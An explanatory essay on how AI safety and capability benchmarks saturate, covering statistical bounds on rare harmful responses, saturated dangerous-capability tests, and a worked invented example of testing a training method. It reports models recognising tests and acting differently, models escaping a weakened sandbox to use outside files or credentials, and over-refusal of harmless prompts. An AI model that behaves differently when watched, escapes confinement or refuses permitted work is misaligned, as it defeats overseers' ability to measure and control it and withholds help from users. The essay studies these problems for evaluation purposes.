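A model with a failure rate of about 3/n has a 5 percent chance of completing n independent trials without a failure. After a test with no failures, a researcher can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This upper bound is 1 percent after 300 trials and 0.01 percent after 30,000. If users send a million such requests, the first bound allows up to 10,000 harmful responses and the second allows up to 100.

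Comparing two models with rare failures takes even more trials. Detecting that a method halves a failure rate of 0.1 percent takes about 47,000 prompts per model, ten times as many as for a rate of 1 percent.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will get, which prompts written by a developer are not. People who want a harmful answer can ask repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting one, the chance of getting at least one in a hundred attempts is about 1 in 100.

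Anthropic's models still fail many times on these tests. Judging by the margins of error, Opus 4.6 probably answered each of the 70,000 prompts in the harder harmful-request test twice, once with extended reasoning and once without. If so, its score of 99.18 percent means that about 1,150 responses were not harmless. Anthropic would probably learn more from reading those responses than from the score.

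Some of those failures may be marking errors, which, like wrong answer keys, matter most when scores are near the maximum. Mowshowitz suspects that the newest model was right in many of its recorded failures and that the marking rules were wrong. The opposite error, in which a judge misses harmful responses, is more dangerous because it can make a bad model look perfect.

A test on which models score near the maximum can still show that a new model is worse than its predecessor. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* lists OpenAI's scores on one safety test as 97.1 percent for GPT-5.2-Thinking, 99.8 for GPT-5.4-Thinking and 96.3 for GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz argues that 99.8 percent is too high for a realistic test. Even if he is right, the rise in the failure rate from 0.2 to 3.7 percent is a useful warning, provided the test had at least a few hundred trials. Developers therefore have a reason to keep running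 old conduct tests even after every model has passed them.

### Tests that can no longer rule out a dangerous capability

Developers also test whether a model could do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack without human help. A high score on these tests is a cause for concern. The test tasks are usually easier than the dangerous activity itself, so if a model fails them, the developer can reasonably conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability. If the model passes, the developer can't rule out the capability from these tests and needs harder ones or another kind of evidence.

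At the time of the February card, Anthropic's policy required stronger precautions for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The card reports that Opus 4.6's scores on AI-research tests had roughly reached the level below which Anthropic could easily rule out this ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of the employees thought Opus 4.6 could do the job with the software available then or soon, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software around it.

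On one of the automated tests, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental harness as with the standard one. A low score on a capability test rules out a capability only if the testers got the best performance they could from the model.

Mowshowitz objects in the first part of his *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model passes every test for a property, either the developer should presume that the model has it or the tests were inadequate. Anthropic largely accepts that its tests were inadequate. They involved short tasks, and an entry-level researcher must also manage long projects and work with other people, so passing them doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could do the job. Mowshowitz's stronger point is that a company sets thresholds in advance so that its later judgement doesn't depend on impressions. Once the tests saturated, Anthropic's decision did depend on impressions.

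By April, a revised policy instead set the threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers a later risk report, describes the company's clearest evaluations as saturated and unable to measure further gains.

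The new threshold depends on an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. In November, Anthropic judged that internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not double its rate of progress. Mowshowitz disputes this, citing an estimate of 1.88 times with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. That interval includes 2, so the estimate doesn't establish whether the company has reached the threshold. He adds that one day after the model's release, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based that statement on what it expects from future models, which its policy counts along with progress already observed, so the filing doesn't establish whether current models had reached the threshold.

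The cyber tests differ in how saturated they are. Mowshowitz describes ExploitBench as essentially saturated by Mythos 5.2, but the model solved 341 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks (39 percent), and some of the rest may be impossible. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5.2 cannot carry out cyber operations fully on its own, and in the September card it sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. Such statements are reassuring only to the extent that the tests would have revealed the capability. Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind, and a developer could answer that by stating before the tests which result would change its mind.

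Some dangerous-capability tests are still far from saturated. In one exercise on biological risk, experts rated research plans that teams had prepared with a model's help, and no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Such a low score is better evidence for ruling out a capability than a pass on an easier test. But the scores depend on the judgement of a few experts, and Mowshowitz doubts that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

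### Selecting models that pass the tests

Developers run many safety tests during training and respond to the results. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model refused too many harmless prompts, traced this to prompts with images, and reduced the problem in later training. Anthropic also added the questions about illegal substances partly to drive improvement in future models. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but a test that has guided training is no longer an independent check on the model.

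If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a test, they may fix the fault or, even without intending to, only stop it from appearing in the test. Suppose a developer produces 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and tests each version on 300 new prompts. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 63 percent. If the developer releases a version that passed and reports the 3/n bound, that bound does not account for the other attempts. Testing the chosen version again on new prompts would correct this error.

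Selection has the opposite effect on dangerous-capability tests, for which Anthropic combines the highest scores that any saved version of Opus 4.6 achieved. Chance then makes the model look more capable than it is, which is a cautious error. Choosing the best conduct score from several versions would make the model look safer than it is. The card's conduct scores avoid this bias because they come from the final version, but the same tests may still have shaped the model during training.

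A developer can judge a model's safety on other evidence as well as test scores. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and research on the model's internal workings. This evidence supports a stronger judgement than any refusal score does, provided the developer hasn't trained the model until the evidence looked reassuring.

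Events outside the planned tests have already changed one risk rating. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, as very low. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

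### Tests that models recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. In the Opus 4.6 card, as quoted in the second part of Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that the model can often distinguish tests from real use, even when it doesn't say so. Counting how often a model voices suspicion therefore misses some cases of recognition. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the problem was not yet distorting the results much. He expected later Opus models to recognise tests more often but mention it less.

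Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39 percent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The test left room for a large change between models, unlike the single-request refusal tests.

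The fall could come from better conduct, better recognition of the test, or both. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but had almost the same escape rate, 3.3 percent, so a model can have a low escape rate without often voicing suspicion. Unvoiced recognition could still have affected both models. The difference between 3.1 and 3.3 percent is well within chance on a test of this size, so the test can no longer rank these two models either.

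A high score on a fixed set of attacks tends to overstate how robust a model is, because developers can train against those attacks and real attackers change their approach when one fails. Anthropic's February card also includes tests with adaptive attackers, which are a better guide, although their results depend on the attackers' skill and effort.

Developers also choose which results to publish and how much to reveal about each test. Anthropic summarizes selected safety evaluations on its Transparency Hub and refers readers to the system card for its complete "publicly reported" results, so it may have other results it hasn't published. In the OpenAI example, Mowshowitz complains that the company did not explain exactly what the test measured. Outsiders can see that GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4-Thinking, but without that explanation they can't judge how much the drop matters to users.

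## How to test a method on harder evaluations

In this invented example, a research group publishes a new training method and reports that it raises a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 77 to 80 percent. Another team wants to know whether the gain is real and whether it extends to harder problems. The steps for testing this follow from the evidence so far and from published advice, which sometimes conflicts.

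### State the claim and the smallest gain worth having

A 3-point gain on MATH-500 is 15 problems. A score of 77 percent has a standard error of 1.9 points, and by Wang's rule of thumb a paired difference has about the same standard error. The published gain is therefore only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be luck.

Before running anything, the team decides that a gain below 2 points would not justify the training. It doesn't base its plans on the claimed 3 points because the true gain is probably smaller, since researchers are more likely to publish a method whose first result was lucky.

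The team also chooses one test in advance to decide the claim. If it ran four independent tests of a useless method and counted any significant difference as a success, it would have a 19 percent chance of a false finding.

### Measure the baseline properly

The team runs the baseline itself instead of copying a published score. It sets aside 200 practice problems that aren't in any of its tests and tries the same four prompts and three temperatures on both versions of the model. It raises the output limit until almost every answer finishes and reads a sample of the answers marked wrong in case the scoring program missed correct ones.

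Published advice differs on the settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running each model at its own best temperature, so that an unsuitable setting doesn't handicap the baseline. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls for matched prompts and sampling budgets, so that the new method doesn't get an advantage. Researchers can address most of both concerns by trying the same options for both versions on practice problems, then keeping the chosen settings fixed for the test.

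The team also counts the questions that each version leaves unanswered. In Tu and colleagues' test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained on R1's solutions left 76. On the questions that all the compared models attempted, the two were almost equally accurate, at 17.4 and 17.5 percent. A method can therefore raise the number of correct answers just by making the model guess more, and a score that ignores wrong answers would not reflect the additional errors.

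### Run a pilot to find tests of the right difficulty

The team runs the baseline on about 100 problems from each candidate test, or on the whole test if it has fewer, and looks for scores between roughly 20 and 80 percent. An item that the model solves 20 or 80 percent of the time still gives 64 percent as much information as one it solves half the time.

| Candidate | Baseline in the pilot | Decision |
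|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77% | Keep as the old test |
| MATH-500 problems with new numbers | 71% | Keep as the fresh test |
| Contests held after the model's release | 41% | Keep as the harder test |
| AIME 2026 | 8% | Drop |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Drop |
| Generated logic grids, medium size | 45% | Keep as the different task |

The model's score of 33 percent on GPQA Diamond makes the benchmark look more suitable than it is, because guessing alone gives 25 percent. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, it knows the answers to only about 11 percent of the questions.

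An average score can fall inside the range even when the problems are split between very easy and very hard, so the team runs the baseline eight times on each pilot problem and checks that it solves many of them sometimes but not always.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, offer a more formal check. They estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks, placed the items on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured how far the items in each benchmark would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. The average distance was 0.164 for MATH-500, one of the highest, and 0.064 for OlympiadBench.

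They also measured the widest gap, or range of difficulty with no items, which is 0.179 of the scale on AIME 2024. They prove that repeated runs can't reliably detect an improvement confined to such a gap, however many there are. This is a worst case, and it would contradict the curve they use to estimate difficulty, which implies that a more able model does better on every item. AIME 2024's gap also mostly reflects the test's small size, since thirty problems spread at random would leave a widest gap of about 0.14.

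The team chooses the tests using only the baseline's scores. If it kept those on which the new method did best in the pilot, it would favor tests where the method scored well by chance.

### Choose a ladder of tests

The four tests are ordered so that each step changes as little as possible. Changing the numbers in the MATH-500 problems makes them less familiar to the model but hardly changes their difficulty. The contest problems are harder and, like the renumbered ones, new to the model, so lost familiarity can't explain a gain that holds on the renumbered problems but disappears on the contest problems. The logic grids test whether the method helps outside mathematics.

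The team judges the claim by the results on the problems with new numbers. Tu and colleagues recommend treating contaminated tests as probes for memorisation, not as evidence of reasoning, and MATH-500 can still serve as such a probe. If the method raises the score on MATH-500 but not on the problems with new numbers, memorisation is a likely cause of the gain.

### Fix the computing cost

Suppose a team's trained model writes 3,000 tokens per answer and its baseline writes 1,000. Tu and colleagues advise giving both versions the same number of attempts and plotting accuracy against that number. Equal attempts would give the trained model three times as many tokens, so the team also tests a vote among three baseline answers. If the vote does as well as one answer from the trained model, users could get the same accuracy from the baseline with the same number of tokens.

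The prompts, settings, harness, hardware and benchmark versions now stay fixed until the study ends.

### Set the number of problems and runs

When both versions answer the same problems k times each, the number of problems needed to detect a gain g with 80 percent power is

problems = 7.85 × (D + A/k) / g²

D is the variance across problems in how much the method truly helps. A is the noise in single answers, summed over the two versions. The team estimates D at 0.02 and A at 0.16 from the practice problems.

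| Answers per problem | Problems needed to detect 2 points | Smallest detectable gain on 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,530 | 5.3 points |
| 4 | about 1,180 | 3.1 points |
| 8 | about 790 | 2.5 points |
| 32 | about 490 | 2.0 points |
| No limit | about 390 | 1.8 points |

MATH-500 can therefore detect a 2-point gain if each version answers every problem 32 times, for a total of 32,000 answers across both versions. No fixed number of runs suits every test, including the thirty that Hochlehnert and colleagues now recommend for AIME. Even with unlimited runs, a 30-problem test with the same D could not detect gains smaller than about 7 points.

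A generator can produce as many logic grids as the team wants, so new grids are a better use of computation than repeated runs on the same ones. If A is 0.24 for the grids, a test with 2,400 grids answered once each can detect a gain as small as 2.9 points. A test with 75 grids answered 32 times each takes the same number of answers but can only detect gains of at least 5.4 points.

A team also needs to repeat the training with different random seeds, because all the runs above test a single trained model. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is sensitive to the seed. If three models trained with different seeds gained 2.7, 3.1 and 0.4 points, the method would be much less dependable than it would seem from any one model's error bars. A team with the budget for only one training run can draw conclusions only about the resulting model, not about the method.

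### Compare paired results, then try another model family

The team compares the two versions problem by problem and gets these results.

| Test | Problems | Baseline | With the method | Gain and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 78.2% | 80.9% | +2.7 (1.3 to 4.1) |
| New numbers | 450 | 72.0% | 74.4% | +2.4 (0.9 to 3.9) |
| Recent contests | 300 | 41.0% | 41.6% | +0.6 (−1.3 to 2.5) |
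| Logic grids | 2,400 | 45.1% | 45.0% | −0.1 (−2.1 to 1.9) |

A method may have an effect even if its result isn't significant, so the team reports "no useful gain" only if the whole interval lies below the smallest gain worth having. It reports "unclear" if the interval includes both zero and that gain. In log-odds, a gain of 2 points from 77 percent equals about 2.8 points on the contests and 2.9 on the logic grids. Each interval ends below the value for its test, so the team can rule out a useful gain on either test.

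It then repeats the training and the deciding test on a model from another family. For this model, the gain on problems with new numbers is 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.8, so the method gives it no useful gain. The published claim was that the method improves mathematical reasoning, but the evidence supports only a gain of two or three points for one model on problems much like those in MATH-500.

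### What the pattern of results suggests

In the table below, "yes" means a clear gain and "no" means no useful gain. If any result is unclear, the team needs more problems before it can use the table.

| Old test | Fresh test | Harder test | Different task | Likely explanations | Test that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better reasoning in general, or a better habit such as working at greater length | A baseline prompted to adopt the same habit |
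| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Better mathematics only | Physics problems that need calculation |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Help that stops at some level of difficulty, or on topics that the harder test contains | One type of problem at several levels of difficulty |
| Yes | No | No | No | Memorised problems, or a method tuned to the old test | Completing old problems from part of their text, and new variants by another writer |
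| No | No | Yes | No | Easier tests near their ceiling, or luck | New problems as hard as those in the harder test |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Loss | Training that displaced another skill | The same training with other tasks mixed in |
| No | No | No | No | A published gain that came from luck, a weak baseline or different settings | An exact rerun of the published set-up |

The invented study fits the row where the method helps only on the old and fresh tests. To find out whether difficulty or topic explains this, the team could pick a topic that appears in both tests, such as counting problems, and compare the gains on problems from easiest to hardest.

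If a gain appears in only one model family, the team should also train a model from that family with random rewards. A similar gain would show that the new reward signal didn't cause the improvement. The control needs several training runs because results with random rewards vary widely.

### What changes for alignment methods

A series of increasingly hard tests for an alignment method has to cover the intended behaviour, its side effects, and general capability. A method that teaches refusal could be tested on old harmful requests, newly written ones, harder ones from people who adapt their attacks, and requests involving a different kind of misuse. Each set of harmful requests needs a matching set of harmless requests on the same subjects to check for unnecessary refusals.

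Detecting a drop in harmful responses from 4 to 2 percent takes about 1,140 harmful prompts per version if each version answers a separate set of prompts once. Detecting a rise in refusals of harmless requests from 5 to 8 percent takes about 1,060 harmless prompts per version. With only 300, a rise from 5 to 7 percent would not be significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the change would run from −1.8 to 5.8 percentage points, so a developer who reported "no significant increase in refusals" might have more than doubled them. By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

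The team should also run capability tests before and after the training, to catch losses as well as gains. Tu and colleagues cite work in which safety training made models worse at mathematics and coding. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability across models, because they found it hard to predict which ones would correlate. They regard a correlation below 40 percent as low, which helps in choosing a benchmark but not in judging a method.

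Tu and colleagues prefer a program to an LLM judge when a program can check the behaviour. Otherwise, they advise varying the judge's prompt and format, testing it on answers designed to fool it, and reporting how much the scores change and how often different judges agree. The team should use at least two judges that come from different developers and were not used in the training. People should also label a random sample of answers, including some on which the judges agree, since two judges can make the same mistake.

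### Whether to write a harder benchmark or repair an old one

Recent contests were hard enough for the hypothetical team. Developers of the strongest models often need a harder benchmark, but writing one takes time and experts, so several groups have tried to get more information from old tests.

Correcting labels is the safest repair because it makes scores more accurate for every later user. It is also often necessary, since Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguity or contamination, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. But correcting labels can't make a test harder once a model can solve every sound item.

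Researchers can also keep only the informative items. Akhtar and colleagues advise larger tests, while the results of *Signal and Noise* favour dropping noisy subtasks. Both can be right, since extra items help only if they are informative. But if researchers keep only the problems that the baseline sometimes fails, they can't see whether the method fails problems that the baseline always solved. Including a random sample of those easy problems would let them check.

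Reweighting keeps every item but counts some more than others. *Revitalizing Saturated Benchmarks* (2025) gives more weight to items it identifies as challenging. It identifies them from models' answers and written reasoning, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. This spreads out the scores of similar models but doesn't necessarily rank them more accurately, and unequal weights add noise. If 50 of 500 equally noisy items count ten times as much as the rest, the average is as noisy as one from about 166 equally weighted items. The paper acknowledges that it did not rigorously check the LLM judge that assesses the reasoning.

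Sun and colleagues suggest weighting difficulty levels evenly when researchers don't know which levels matter. They prove that this is the safest choice if the gain could lie anywhere on the scale. But the scale depends on the easiest and hardest items. If difficulties run from −3 to 3, an item at 0 sits in the middle. Adding one item of difficulty 6 puts the item at 0 only a third of the way up, and even weighting then gives more weight to different problems.

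Sun and colleagues' other remedy, BenchFill, rewrites existing problems to fill gaps in difficulty. A language model writes variants of problems near a gap, twelve models attempt them to measure their difficulty, and the best variants become the starting point for the next round. People review the final problems. Adding three problems to each benchmark shrank the three largest gaps by an average of 33 percent, compared with 18 percent for simpler rewriting with the same budget. Sun and colleagues also expanded AIME 2024 from 30 problems to 50. The 20 extra problems reduce noise too, but probably less than 20 independent problems would, because a model that can solve a problem can often solve its variants.

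### Judging correct answers more closely

SEAL keeps the old problems and changes only the judging, which it runs as a knockout tournament between models' answers. An LLM judge first sorts the eight answers to a problem into rough tiers and uses these to set the draw. It then decides each match using fixed principles, such as correctness and clarity, and a checklist. Between rounds, a "meta-judge" adds more detailed items to the checklist. For example, one HumanEval problem requires a function to check whether three numbers are integers. Its checklist began with a general item about untested details and later included an item on whether the code rejects 3.0.

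On HumanEval, SEAL cost $58.67, compared with $173.79 for judging every pair of answers, but most of that saving doesn't depend on the meta-judge. Without it, the same tournament cost $47.62, and its correlation with the full comparison was 0.93, compared with 0.95 for SEAL. Scoring each answer separately also reached 0.95 and cost $17.10. The meta-judge made more difference on GSM8K, where it raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.83, but separate scoring reached 0.81.

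Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for all the judging, including the full comparison, so these correlations don't show that the rankings predict success on harder problems. A team with one method and one baseline has only two answers to compare per problem, so it doesn't need a tournament, but the detailed checklists could still be useful. When a judge finds that code accepts 3.0 as an integer, the team can add an automatic test for that fault, so later users won't need the judge to catch it.

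*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) checked its judgements against harder problems. Its judges compared transcripts of problems that models had solved correctly, and the study used these comparisons to predict the models' ability on problems outside the saturated set. The squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. That baseline assumed no progress, and a forecast that extended the recent trend would have been a stronger baseline. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in mathematics or science.

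The approach also failed when the first widely used reasoning models arrived in early 2025. Judges underestimated the models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale, and hiding the written reasoning removed only about half of the squared error. A new training method may likewise change how a model writes its solutions. Transcripts can help researchers find out what changed, but they are not yet a substitute for problems that the baseline sometimes fails.

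### The costs of very hard tests

Hard tests are expensive to run because models write more on hard problems. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 items, found that the number of tokens per problem grows roughly exponentially with difficulty. FrontierMath Erdős allows $300 for each of its 68 problems, so one full run could cost $20,400. Ten runs each of a baseline and a trained model could cost $408,000. If both models solved only two or three problems, the team would learn very little about the method despite that expense.

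Few people can write or check very hard problems, so the tests are small and their answer keys are less certain. The corrections to FrontierMath show that expert review before release is not enough. A team that uses such a test should have experts re-examine every problem on which the two versions disagree, without telling them which version gave which answer. The experts should also check problems where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Computer-checked proofs avoid most of this work, but only if the formal statement matches the intended problem.

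A 7B model usually scores so close to zero on a very hard test that the results can't show whether a method helps, which is called a floor effect. A very hard test makes sense when the baseline already solves a fair share of it, or when the claim is that a method lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. To test that claim, researchers should give the baseline the same total computation as the method and many attempts at each problem, and have someone check the reasoning behind every correct answer.
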